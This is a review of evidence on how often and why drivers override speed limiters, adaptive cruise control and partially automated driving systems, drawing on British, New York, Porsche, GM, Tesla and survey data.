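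Drivers overrode ISA for about 9% of the distance they drove on roads with a known speed limit. Nearly half of the overridden distance was on 70 mph roads, which made up 28% of the driving. The limiter resumed whenever the car dropped below the limit, so a car with its limiter overridden was nearly always speeding. Overriding therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the speeding that remained on 70 mph roads, but less than a quarter of it on 30 mph roads, where most of the other speeding was creep.

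These percentages measure distance, not the number of times drivers overrode the limiter. On a motorway, a driver could press the button once and stay at 78 mph for twenty miles, but in a town the limiter would come back on when the car slowed for the next junction, and the driver would have to override it again. The figures therefore probably overstate how much more willing drivers were to override on motorways than in towns.

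Even so, the pattern roughly fits the time-saving bias described earlier. Driving ten miles at 78 mph instead of 70 saves about 53 seconds, yet drivers overrode ISA for twice as large a share of the distance on 70 mph roads as on 30 mph roads. The results from 20 mph zones don't fit, but the cars covered only about 1,000 km in them with ISA on. The trial can't distinguish this bias from a simpler explanation suggested by Lai and colleagues, that drivers consider speeding acceptable on a motorway but not in a town.

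### Who overrode the limiter, and how this changed

Men overrode ISA more than women, and drivers under 40 did so more than older ones. On 30 mph roads, for example, men overrode it for 9.3% of the distance and women for 6.6%. Before the trial, the researchers used a questionnaire to separate drivers with stronger intentions to speed from those with weaker ones. Those with stronger intentions overrode ISA more on 70 mph roads, but the two groups behaved alike in built-up areas. This is better evidence of selective recruitment than Jamson's eight drivers provide, although the difference between the groups appears mainly where there are few pedestrians.

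Drivers overrode the limiter more often as they got used to it. Some people drove much further than others, so after several thousand kilometres only those who drove the most were left in the data, and a change in the average might have reflected who they were rather than a change in behaviour. Lai and colleagues therefore grouped drivers by the total distance they covered, so that each group contained the same people throughout. Overriding still rose, which a trial lasting a few days would have missed, and it did not level off at any consistent point.

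The rise may have happened because drivers learned where the limiter annoyed them or discovered how easy it was to override. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they felt more able to override it. They may also have stopped thinking about the computer in the boot that was recording them. If so, the later months are a better guide to everyday use than the earlier ones.

When the researchers turned ISA off in the sixth month, speeding returned to about its original level. This strengthens the case that ISA had caused the reduction, which matters because the trial had no control group. It also suggests that four months of driving more slowly had not taught people to do so without ISA.

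After driving with ISA, though, drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner. This change was reasonable, because average speeds fell by 0.7 mph on 30 mph roads and by 3.1 mph on 70 mph roads, which adds very roughly 38 seconds and 26 seconds respectively to a ten-mile drive. But drivers were also more likely than before to think that speeding would make them feel good, and they reported more time pressure while driving.

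Drivers overrode the limiter more often as the trial went on. This counts against the theory that they were impatient only because they misjudged how much it delayed them, since learning the true delay should have made them more patient. Stated intentions are evidently a poor substitute for recordings of how people drive with a limiter. Drivers expressed weaker intentions to speed at the end of the trial than at the beginning, but sped about as much, and their initial intentions explained only 11% of the variation in how much they sped.

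### What overriding costs in safety

The Leeds researchers later estimated the effect of fitting ISA to every car in Britain. A limiter that drivers could not override would prevent about 29% of injury crashes, one that they could override about 12%, and a display of the speed limit about 3%. They calculated these figures from changes in speed, because the trial was far too small to estimate them from injury counts.

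By these figures, letting drivers override the limiter loses nearly three-fifths of the benefit, even though drivers in the trial overrode it for only about 9% of the distance. The loss can be this large because a limiter does nothing for most of a trip. Its benefit comes mostly where the driver would otherwise speed, which is also where drivers override it. The creep above the limit may also explain part of the loss.

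The trial's one hint about crashes comes from sudden hard braking. The cars recorded 19 such events in 308,320 km with the limiter working and 24 in 242,860 km without it. The rate was lower with the limiter, but the numbers are small, and the researchers had no video to show what had happened.

### City fleets in New York and London

New York City's Department of Citywide Administrative Services, which manages the city's vehicles, began fitting them with speed limiters in 2022. It had equipped about 500 vehicles by October 2024 and about 700 by May 2026, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026). In most of the driving, the limiter stopped the vehicle from accelerating only once it was about 11 mph over the speed limit, the point at which the city's speed cameras issue tickets. Drivers can't switch the limiter off, but they can override it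 for 15 seconds by pressing a button on the dashboard.

Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, compared 270 vehicles with ISA to 270 without it, matched as closely as possible by model, year and city agency. They looked at the 60 days before and after each limiter was switched on. Traffic in New York is often too congested for anyone to speed, so they excluded the time when a vehicle was going 5 mph or more below the limit.

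| Vehicles | Time more than 11 mph over the limit, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ISA | 3.17% | 1.14% | 64% less |
| Without ISA | 3.13% | 3.43% | 10% more |

The reduction was about 50% on 25 mph streets and 82% on 50 mph roads. The control vehicles did not improve, so the limiter almost certainly caused the change. But the 64% fall in municipal speeding that DCAS (2024) announced covered only speeding by more than 11 mph. The limiter allowed vehicles to reach 36 mph on a 25 mph street, and vehicles with ISA spent as much time as before speeding by less than 11 mph.

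DCAS (2023) reported earlier that the first 50 vehicles had stayed within the set limits 99% of the time, but the later evaluation suggests that drivers did about as well before ISA. Drivers had a chance to speed in only about a fifth of their driving time, and before ISA they were more than 11 mph over the limit for 3.17% of that fifth, or about 0.7% of all their driving. The comparison is rough because the first trial also tested a stricter setting at the speed limit itself.

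DCAS also put limiters in 158 vehicles that had attracted speeding tickets or alerts. Yahoodik and colleagues analysed 130 of them over 30 days before and after, and found that the time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%, while the time spent speeding by less than that rose slightly. This is encouraging, because a voluntary system might not reach these drivers. However, these vehicles had no control group, and vehicles chosen for their bad records tend to do better afterwards even if nothing changes, since a bad record is partly bad luck. The same problem affects a comparison within the main group, where 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst initial records improved, but only 89 of the 116 with the best.

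Yahoodik and colleagues summarise a Transport for London evaluation that also found less speeding with ISA. On two bus routes, the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% and from 17.8% to 3.3%. In the organisation's other vehicles, speeding events per 1,000 miles fell by 60% in 20 mph zones and by 89% in 60 mph zones.

### How often New York's drivers pressed the button

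Yahoodik and colleagues do not report the number of overrides, and it can't be worked out from the speeding that remained, because a vehicle can also exceed the cap by coasting downhill or entering a street with a lower limit.

Press reports conflict on how often drivers pressed the button. Streetsblog NYC reported in *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* that drivers of the first 50 vehicles pressed it more than 600 times in 133,400 miles, or about 4.5 times per 1,000 miles. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, had earlier given 498 presses and a rate of 0.13 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, 498 presses would take 3.8 million miles, more than the whole programme had covered two years later, so the rate must be wrong. Streetsblog's figure is at least consistent with the mileage DCAS announced.

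Either way, overriding was much rarer than in the British trial. If drivers had made all 600 presses at 60 mph, each would have overridden the system for a quarter of a mile, or 150 miles in total. That is about 0.1% of the distance driven, compared with 9% in the British trial. Most of the presses came in the early weeks, while drivers were getting used to the system, whereas in Britain overriding became more common with experience. Keith Kerman, the DCAS official in charge of the fleet, told Streetsblog NYC in 2026 that drivers rarely used the button after trying it out, though he gave no number.

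The limiters' designs probably explain much of the difference. A British driver who wanted to do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone had to override the limiter, while a New York driver could do it without touching the button. Once overridden, the British limiter stayed off until the driver slowed down or pressed the green button. A New York driver who wanted to cruise at 80 mph would have had to press the button four times a minute, which would be tiresome even for someone who wasn't afraid of being caught.

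### Whether employees can stand in for private drivers

New York's drivers had reason to fear being caught misusing the button, since DCAS tracks its vehicles live and, as Yahoodik and colleagues point out, a manager can respond by changing the settings remotely. Employees may also have less to gain from hurrying, since those paid by the hour don't lose free time by arriving late at a work site. Both differences would make city workers override less than private drivers with the same equipment.

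The British trial allows a more direct comparison, because private motorists and employees drove identical cars. Private motorists overrode ISA slightly more overall, and more in built-up areas, but employees overrode it more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues suggest that employers had impressed on their staff the need to obey limits in towns, but that the staff had few qualms about speeding on fast roads. Being an employee therefore made little difference by itself. However, these employees were volunteers in a university study, which is a milder form of observation than being tracked by a manager on a live map.

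People who drive for work can also feel pressure to hurry. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, spoke to managers at nine organisations, mostly haulage firms, that had adopted limiters or were about to. Some drivers at one firm felt pressure to keep to schedules that assumed they would speed. Managers of all but one fleet said drivers had reacted badly at first, and two fleets lost a very small number of drivers over the limiters. Most drivers came to accept them, although some managers described the drivers as "resigned" rather than pleased.

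A private driver who felt the same way could switch the limiter off instead of resigning, so the fleets provide little evidence of how many people would do that. They can show how a limiter affects speeds when it stays on, and whether people get used to it if they have no choice. Two managers thought that new recruits accepted ISA more readily because they had never driven a truck without it. If that is true of car drivers too, resistance may fade as people learn to drive in cars that already have it. However, managers have an interest in believing that their drivers are content, and the researchers did not report interviews with the drivers.

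New York may soon provide a better test. In May 2026, state lawmakers agreed to let the city require limiters in private cars that collect 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year, a rule that would affect about 15,000 people. Kerman said the state would have to consider whether these drivers should have an override button.

### Impatience, other traffic and wrong speed limits

The trials recorded button presses and speeds, so they seldom show why a driver acted. When researchers did ask, drivers complained most often about other vehicles. Drivers in Jamson's study felt pushed along by the traffic behind them. In the six-month trial, drivers thought ISA made most driving safer but felt at greater risk when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic. Truck drivers worried about merging and about aggression from the drivers they were holding up. Kerman described the main difficulty in New York as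 "you're going the speed limit and nobody else is".

Drivers who say they override the limiter because of surrounding traffic may simply want to go faster, and a trial can't rule that out. But the explanation can be tested. If surrounding traffic is the problem, people should override less as more cars have limiters, whereas drivers who simply like speed will continue to override. Trials with a few dozen equipped cars exaggerate the effect of traffic on overriding, because the drivers around an equipped car are nearly always free to speed.

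Some overrides correct a speed limiter's mistakes, as its designers would want. In New York, where roads run alongside and on top of one another, the limiter sometimes applied the wrong road's speed limit, and staff had to redraw the boundaries on its map by hand. Haulage firms had the same trouble on slip roads, where a truck trying to join a motorway might be held to the limit of a nearby street. One firm wanted an override button because a new limit could take several seconds to register, according to *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist* in *Truck News*.

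### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A limiter affects only the top speed. A car that drives itself also decides how hard to brake, how large a gap to leave and how long to wait at a junction. Copying the owner's driving style might keep the owner from intervening, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people want this.

Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, had people experience different automated driving styles in a simulator. Most preferred their own style or a similar one. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people preferred a more defensive style than their own. They tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. Their preferences also depended on the situation.

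The results of the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. People in both may have wanted a car that drove the way they thought they did, and one group may have judged its own driving more accurately than the other. The results will also depend on which driving styles the researchers offer and which manoeuvres they test. A person who is no longer steering can't anticipate the car's next movement, so braking that felt normal when they did it themselves may feel abrupt when the car does it.

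Both of these experiments measured which style people preferred, but people may put up with a style they don't prefer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring interventions in *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles*. They put people in a simulated self-driving car that approached junctions in a conservative, moderate or aggressive way, and had them press the accelerator or brake when they were dissatisfied. People pressed the accelerator more often and harder when the car drove conservatively, and the brake more often and harder when it drove aggressively. The further the car's style was from a person's own, the more often they pressed the brake.

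So a cautious car can provoke interventions even if people say they like caution. Slowing it down to please the drivers in Basu's experiment might produce more of the accelerator presses that Lee and colleagues recorded, while speeding it up would produce more braking. However, a press that only registers dissatisfaction has no consequences for the driver, and people in a simulator have no real journey to make. The British motorists were making real journeys, and they overrode their limiters more as the months went by.

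## Recordings of everyday driving with cruise control and partial automation

Schwager and colleagues also studied real journeys, in which Porsche employees commuted with automated speed control. They asked the employees to use the function as much as possible for a week, to step in whenever they felt the need, and then to hand control back. The employees recorded a reason for every intervention. Seventeen of the 26 participants produced usable data, covering 165 drives and 4,334 km, mostly on rural roads.

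### Why seventeen commuters stepped in

The drivers intervened 3,335 times, including changes to the chosen speed. That is about 20 times per drive, or once every 1.7 minutes. The percentages below are averages across drivers, so each driver counts equally, however much they drove.

| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Wanted a different speed for a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
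| Wanted to speed up earlier or slow down later at a change of limit | 10.3% |
| Wanted stronger acceleration or different car-following | 3.4% |
| Traffic that the function was not built to handle | 27.7% |
| Function missed a vehicle or followed the wrong one | 7.0% |
| Function had the wrong speed limit or map data | 5.3% |
| Accidental, unexplained or other | 6.0% |

The first four reasons are matters of personal preference and make up 53.7% of interventions. Most of these drivers wanted to go faster, and their interventions make up roughly 44% of the total. On straight roads, 85% of the interventions raised the speed, usually to slightly above the legal limit. About two-thirds of those at bends, turns and roundabouts also raised the speed. Where the speed limit changed, all the interventions came from drivers who found the car too slow to speed up or too quick to slow down.

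This is probably the best available estimate of how often a car feels slow to its driver, but it overstates how often that feeling leads to a takeover. In about 16% of all interventions, the driver used the lever to raise the chosen speed above the limit, and the function stayed on. That leaves at most 28% in which a driver took control to go faster. Some of those drivers may have been keeping up with other traffic rather than impatient.

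Another 40% of interventions had little to do with the drivers' preferences. Nearly half of the traffic cases involved braking to give way and a quarter braking for a red light, neither of which the function can do. The drivers also had to respond about 96 times, or more than once every two drives, to a vehicle that the function had failed to detect, so never intervening would have been dangerous.

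Drivers differed a good deal. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the cases in which a driver braked for a lower limit later than the function would have. The drivers also had different routes, which may explain some of the variation, since a driver whose commute has no roundabouts has no occasion to override the car's handling of them.

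All 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. Those who intervened more often also tended to be less satisfied with the function (a rank correlation of −0.60 with interventions per minute). Schwager and colleagues conclude that interventions reduce satisfaction, especially those made in conditions the function was designed for, but a sample of 17 is weak support for this. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions in those conditions and −0.32 for interventions outside them, a difference that could easily be chance. People who disliked the function for some other reason may also have intervened more. And drivers had to record a spoken explanation for each intervention, a nuisance that ordinary owners don't face.

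The study can't show whether dissatisfied drivers would have switched the function off, because they had been asked to avoid long stretches of manual driving. Its drivers were also unusual. Schwager and colleagues chose employees who already knew the function, because newcomers in earlier tests had used it more cautiously, and gave them a Cayenne or a 911. A sports-car maker's employee driving a 911 may be less willing to keep to a speed limit than most people are. The winding commutes gave the drivers many occasions to disagree with the function, and it never steered, so the results may not carry over to partial automation on a motorway.

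### Takeovers from Super Cruise and Autopilot

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have recorded more than 750,000 miles of driving in cars with partial automation. Pnina Gershon and her MIT colleagues studied 14 people who each spent a month driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a General Motors (GM) system that allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. Drivers and the system passed control back and forth about ten times per trip, and the system began fewer than 1% of these transfers. Gershon had expected drivers to turn Super Cruise on when it became available and leave it on until their exit, according to Automotive News' *MIT study sheds light on how real-life drivers actually use GM's Super Cruise* (2021).

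There were 5,343 transfers in 1,690 trips, or about three per trip, so the average of ten presumably excludes trips in which nobody used the automation. Gershon's team also examined 428 complete disengagements by hand and sorted them by purpose. "Strategic" ones prepared for a long stretch of manual driving, for example before an exit. "Manoeuvre" ones were for actions such as overtaking, and "control" ones were adjustments to what other drivers were doing. Mostly, drivers wanted to do something the system could not yet do, such as change lanes, or they felt like driving for a while. They were hardly ever responding to a perceived danger. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, reported that the drivers "simply preferred to drive", a description that omits those who took over to change lanes.

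If drivers take over because a feature is missing, adding it should reduce takeovers. A later version of Super Cruise can change lanes when the driver asks. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, found that drivers using that version asked the system to change lanes more often than they overrode it by steering. Tesla drivers used a similar feature less. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) examined 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers and found that they made more by hand than with the feature, even where they used Tesla's Autopilot more than they drove manually.

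LeBlanc and colleagues also found that drivers changed lanes 54% to 75% less often per mile with Super Cruise on. The difference was largest in heavier traffic, where people change lanes often when driving manually. Handing over the steering may make drivers more willing to stay behind a slow lorry. But drivers who lose patience may also switch Super Cruise off before pulling out, and those lane changes would count as manual.

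Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, studied Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways. They were mainly interested in supervision, specifically where drivers looked as they took over. A follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, used 290 takeovers from highway driving. The researchers selected only non-critical takeovers, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many takeovers are urgent.

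Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, used recordings of eight men driving with Super Cruise and eight with Autopilot to compare the two systems. They extracted 739 takeovers, each with at least ten seconds of automated driving before it and at least ten seconds of manual driving after it. They then used an algorithm to group the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterwards.

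In 63% of the takeovers, the driver carried on at highway speed with no sharp braking or steering. Around 40% of these drivers reached an exit or a minor road within a minute, so many were probably preparing to leave the highway. In another 23%, the driver braked, often because of an exit or slow traffic ahead. The driver accelerated sharply from low speed in only 54 takeovers (7%). In the rest, the driver made large steering movements at low speed.

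The 54 accelerating takeovers look the most like impatience. They happened at around 25 mph, close behind another vehicle. In the ten seconds before the 12 takeovers from Super Cruise, the car slowed by an average of 11.5 mph, compared with about 3 mph before an ordinary takeover. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers were reacting to unwanted braking, which is plausible and resembles Porsche drivers' complaint that their car was "too sluggish" in stop-and-go traffic. However, the result depends on six drivers, and a car can slow by 11.5 mph over ten seconds without braking hard. The 42 accelerating takeovers from Autopilot did not follow any unusual slowing, but the car had been steering a little more than usual, so those drivers may have disliked the steering.

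Impatient drivers may account for more of the largest group than the recordings show. A driver who takes over at 63 mph and gradually speeds up to 70 looks much the same in a recording as one getting ready for an exit.

### When drivers want the car to be more cautious

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a much larger collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recorders ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driving system that owners can add to their cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and the device only recorded. People who install such a device are presumably keener on automation than the average driver.

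Reviewers removed takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign, and those whose context was unclear, which left 6,206. Up to 62% of the takeovers may therefore have been planned manoeuvres, which fits what Gershon found with Super Cruise.

Wang and Zhou then looked at takeovers in which the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, and used it to predict how a human driver would have behaved in the final second of automated approach. The key variable in the model was "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.1 per second. For every 0.01 by which the car's looming value exceeded the model's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

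These drivers seem to have stepped in because the car was braking later or less firmly than they would have. A more aggressive car would have made them intervene more. But the measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly. The analysis also covered only cars closing on another vehicle, so it could not have detected a driver who was bored with following at a steady distance.

Many takeovers were responses to real hazards. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger. Of these, 43% involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead and 11% a sudden cut-in. In 97 of the cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the recorded signals missed, picked up late or misrepresented. Because Wang and Zhou selected the cases for their danger, we can't use them to estimate how common such hazards are, but leaving the system on in these cases would often have been a mistake.

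Acceleration is far more prominent in the Porsche data than in either of these collections, perhaps partly because the studies defined takeovers differently. Wang and Zhou, like Yang and colleagues, recorded only takeovers in which the system disengaged. Schwager and colleagues also counted overrides with the accelerator, which the other two studies would have missed whenever the system stayed on.

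### Whether drivers switch the system back on

A driver may make a brief correction, such as taking over to pass a lorry and restarting the system a minute later, or may give up on the system, at least for that day, and drive the rest of the trip by hand. In the Porsche study, these cases can't be told apart because the drivers had instructions to hand control back.

By a rough estimate from Wang and Zhou's totals, drivers switched the system back on after at least 84% of takeovers. There were 16,446 takeovers in 2,585 drives, an average of more than six per drive. Drivers have to switch the system back on before they can take over again, so they must have done so after every takeover except the last one of each drive. Many of those last takeovers must have come as drivers left the highway or arrived. Gershon's study found about ten transfers of control per trip, so its drivers must also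 have switched Super Cruise back on several times in a typical trip.

Most takeovers are therefore corrections or interruptions. But these figures cover only drives in which someone used the system, so a driver who tried it for a week and then stopped using it would barely affect them. To find such drivers, researchers need records from whole fleets, including cars in which the system stays off.

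### How much driving people do with the systems on

GM and the University of Michigan have collected such records from owners' cars through GM's built-in data connection. In *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation*, LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) followed about 2,640 Cadillacs for 14 months. Drivers of a quarter of the cars never used Super Cruise. Across all the cars, drivers had it on for 18% of their distance on compatible motorways, and half of all periods of use lasted less than 2.7 miles.

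The share was much higher, 45%, when the system was "ready", which requires, among other things, that the driver has already switched on ACC. Much of the disuse therefore came from drivers who had not switched on ACC and so had not yet experienced how Super Cruise drove on that trip. A few drivers had no choice, because Super Cruise locks itself off until the car is restarted if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. That had happened at least once in 32% of the cars whose drivers used Super Cruise.

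The 2024 study covered 5,829 newer vehicles over ten months and had similar results. In 28% of the vehicles, the driver never engaged the system. Of the stretches driven with the system on, 15% were shorter than 0.6 miles and 15% were longer than 12.4 miles.

People who borrow a car for a study use its automation more. In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, 120 people borrowed cars for four weeks and drove 216,585 miles on motorways and other roads, about a third of them with steering and speed control both active. Borrowers may be curious about an unfamiliar feature, or feel that the researchers expect them to use it. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, based on 47 vehicles, reports a similar figure of 32%, but this is the share of time the system was on during only those trips in which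 the driver used it.

The most recent figures come from Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence that the company compiled to win European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In North America in 2025, owners of cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion miles using FSD, about 4.5 times as many as in 2024. Teslas with active safety features were driven manually for another 25 billion miles. FSD accounted for about 7% of the combined total, but the share among owners who bought it is presumably a good deal higher, because the 25 billion miles include cars whose owners never did.

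### Letting drivers choose the speed

When the Porsche drivers wanted to go faster on a straight road, they usually raised the chosen speed and kept using the function. With ordinary ACC, a driver can choose a speed above the limit from the start. In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported on 40 drivers in the Boston area who had borrowed cars with ACC, some of which also had lane centring. On limited-access highways in free-flowing traffic, the drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit with the systems on than when driving manually.

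Yang and colleagues' data suggest the same about Autopilot. In the ten seconds before an ordinary takeover, the car's lowest speed was on average 5.9 mph above the limit, so these drivers are unlikely to have taken over because the car was keeping to the limit. For Super Cruise, the average was 1.4 mph above the limit.

The GM studies and the IIHS result could both be true, although they appear to contradict each other. LeBlanc and colleagues compared driving on matched stretches of road in free-flowing traffic. They found that the median speed was almost identical with and without Super Cruise, and that the highest speed was between 1 and 2 mph lower with it. Someone driving manually on a road with a 65 mph limit might vary between 62 and 70 mph, speeding for part of the time. With cruise control set to 67 mph, the same driver would be speeding all the time, at nearly the same average speed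 and with a lower peak.

Drivers evidently keep a system on when it goes at the speed they want, which weakens the link between use and safety. A driver who sets ACC to 75 mph where the limit is 65 doesn't need to override it to go faster, so the records show continued use even though the driver is speeding.

### When drivers choose to engage

Drivers use these systems more in some conditions than in others. In 2022, LeBlanc and colleagues compared the conditions of automated and manual driving on motorways. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds of being in a given condition were twice as high with the system on as during manual driving.

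| Condition | ACC compared with manual driving | Super Cruise compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 4.36 | 6.87 |
| Outside urban areas | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Night | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| No rain | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Straight or gently curving road | 1.28 | 1.47 |

Traffic has by far the largest effect on when drivers use the systems. Most of these choices are sensible, because drivers use the systems where they work best and do the harder driving themselves. But these choices also make the systems appear safer than they are, since a mile on an empty, dry, straight road is less likely to end in a crash with or without the system. Drivers' preference for using the systems at night probably makes them appear less safe.

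This bias could be large. Suppose that half of all manual miles are in free-flowing traffic and that the risk of a crash is four times as high in heavier traffic. If a free-flowing mile has a risk of 1, the average manual mile has a risk of 2.5. With an odds ratio of 6.87, 87% of Super Cruise miles would be in free-flowing traffic, and the average Super Cruise mile would have a risk of 1.38. Super Cruise would then seem to reduce crashes by 45% even if it had no effect on safety. The two assumptions are invented but not extreme.

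### Whether engaged miles are safer

Tesla reports reductions of about this size. Compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on busier town roads and 40% fewer on minor local roads. They also had 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions, and their automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often.

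Breaking the results down by type of road removes one source of bias. Highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles, so a single comparison of all miles would have favored FSD for that reason alone. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It advises readers to treat the results as associations, not as effects of FSD. Elsewhere on the same dashboard, it calls FSD demonstrably safer than manual driving, a claim that such associations cannot support.

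Drivers' choice of traffic probably can't explain the 69% figure by itself. Under the assumptions in the calculation above, using a system only in free-flowing traffic would produce an apparent reduction of 60%. Other differences could add to this. People who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't, and the manual group seems to include older cars with older safety equipment. FSD may well prevent crashes when an attentive driver supervises it, but these comparisons leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

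Tesla also reports that its engineering cars drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. LeBlanc and colleagues give a reference rate of 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, presumably for American driving. At that rate, 1.6 crashes would be expected over this distance, and there would be about a one in five chance of having none by luck alone. Engineers are also not typical drivers.

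The GM studies come closer to a fair comparison because they matched drives with and without Super Cruise by vehicle, stretch of road, time of day and type of day. In the 2024 data, which included 105,748 matched passes, hard braking was 37% less frequent with Super Cruise when traffic was mostly free-flowing, and 22% less frequent when traffic was free-flowing only half the time.

Matching did not remove all the bias. In the 2022 study, median speeds in heavier traffic were 2 mph higher with Super Cruise than in matched manual driving. A system that follows the car in front can't make the queue move faster, so LeBlanc and colleagues suggest that drivers switched it on when the traffic was lighter. If so, lighter traffic may also explain some of the reduction in hard braking.

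When a gap closes quickly and the driver brakes, the system disengages, and the hard braking that follows counts as manual. The 2022 analysis of braking did not cover the period after the system disengaged. Of the 214 Super Cruise takeovers that Yang and colleagues studied, 52 led to strong braking, with an average peak nearly twice the GM studies' threshold for a hard-braking event. Wang and Zhou found a similar problem with near-collisions. In 78.5% of cases where the car was closing on another vehicle at disengagement, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Crash statistics have the same problem, because classifying crashes by who was in control at impact would attribute to the driver failures that the driver had tried to correct.

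### Comparing cars instead of miles

Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing cars that have a system with similar cars that don't, regardless of when the system is on. The result then doesn't depend on when drivers choose to engage the system or on the exact moment of a takeover. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, made this comparison using crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

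*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), which GM paid for, used the same approach with police reports from 12 states. It found no detectable difference between Cadillacs with Super Cruise and Cadillacs that had equally good crash-avoidance features but no Super Cruise. Of eight relevant crashes on compatible roads for which GM had usable records, one happened during or near a period of Super Cruise use. If the system made no difference and drivers used it for 18% of the distance, one or two would be expected.

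This method can miss a benefit if drivers seldom use the system. If Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles on compatible roads, cars that had it would have only 4% fewer such crashes. Leslie and colleagues had data on 276 crashes. They calculated that they would need 14,542 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, assuming that a quarter of the cars had the system. If drivers used it for 40% of those miles, 3,584 crashes would be enough.

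## Surveys, interviews and checks of which systems are switched on

Recordings of everyday driving seldom show why a driver switched a system off, and most cover systems that drivers have to switch on themselves. For systems that are on by default, such as ISA, most of the evidence comes from asking drivers. Surveys also cover lane-keeping systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane or nudge the car back into it, and automatic emergency braking. Depending on the survey, 18% to 60% of drivers say they switch off at least one safety system.

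### How many drivers say they switch systems off

Two of the surveys are British. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* is by Which?, a consumer organisation, and *Vehicle safety technology* is by Brake, a road safety charity working with Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring equipment. In Australia, the insurer AAMI (2025) surveyed drivers in general, while its competitor IAG surveyed drivers whose cars have these systems, as Hines reports in *New IAG study*. The German Road Safety Council surveyed truck drivers, and ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports the results.

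| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, January 2025 | 1,561 UK car owners | Turning off at least one of five systems at least some of the time | 54% |
| Brake, March 2025 | 2,016 UK drivers | Having switched off at least one system | 35% |
| AAMI, June 2025 | 2,007 Australian drivers | Ever having "dialled down or turned off" a safety feature | 18% |
| IAG, August 2025 | 2,024 Australian drivers of equipped cars | Turning off at least one system | 60% |
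| German Road Safety Council, published 2026 | More than 500 truck drivers | Not using their systems continuously | 59% |
| The same truck drivers | | Switching systems off frequently | Nearly 20% |

AAMI got the lowest figure, although it asked whether drivers had "ever" switched a system off, which should produce the highest figure because a single occasion counts. This is probably mainly because it surveyed all drivers, including many whose cars had little to switch off. IAG used the same polling firm two months later, according to Paint & Panel, a trade magazine, but surveyed only people with equipped cars.

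The two Australian results may differ only because the surveys asked different groups of drivers. Hines cites a projection that about 40% of Australian vehicles will have these systems by 2031, so the share in 2025 was presumably lower. If 30% of the drivers AAMI surveyed had an equipped car, and only they could answer yes, then the 18% of all drivers who did so would be 60% of those with a system to switch off. The 30% is a guess, and it may be too low because AAMI also counted features such as parking assist, which many older cars have.

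The British surveys' results differ partly because they counted different groups of drivers. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* shows that Which? counted only drivers whose cars had at least one of the systems, and gives the sample as 1,584. Brake counted all drivers, including the 19% who had none of the features on its list. Excluding that 19% raises Brake's figure from 35% to 43%.

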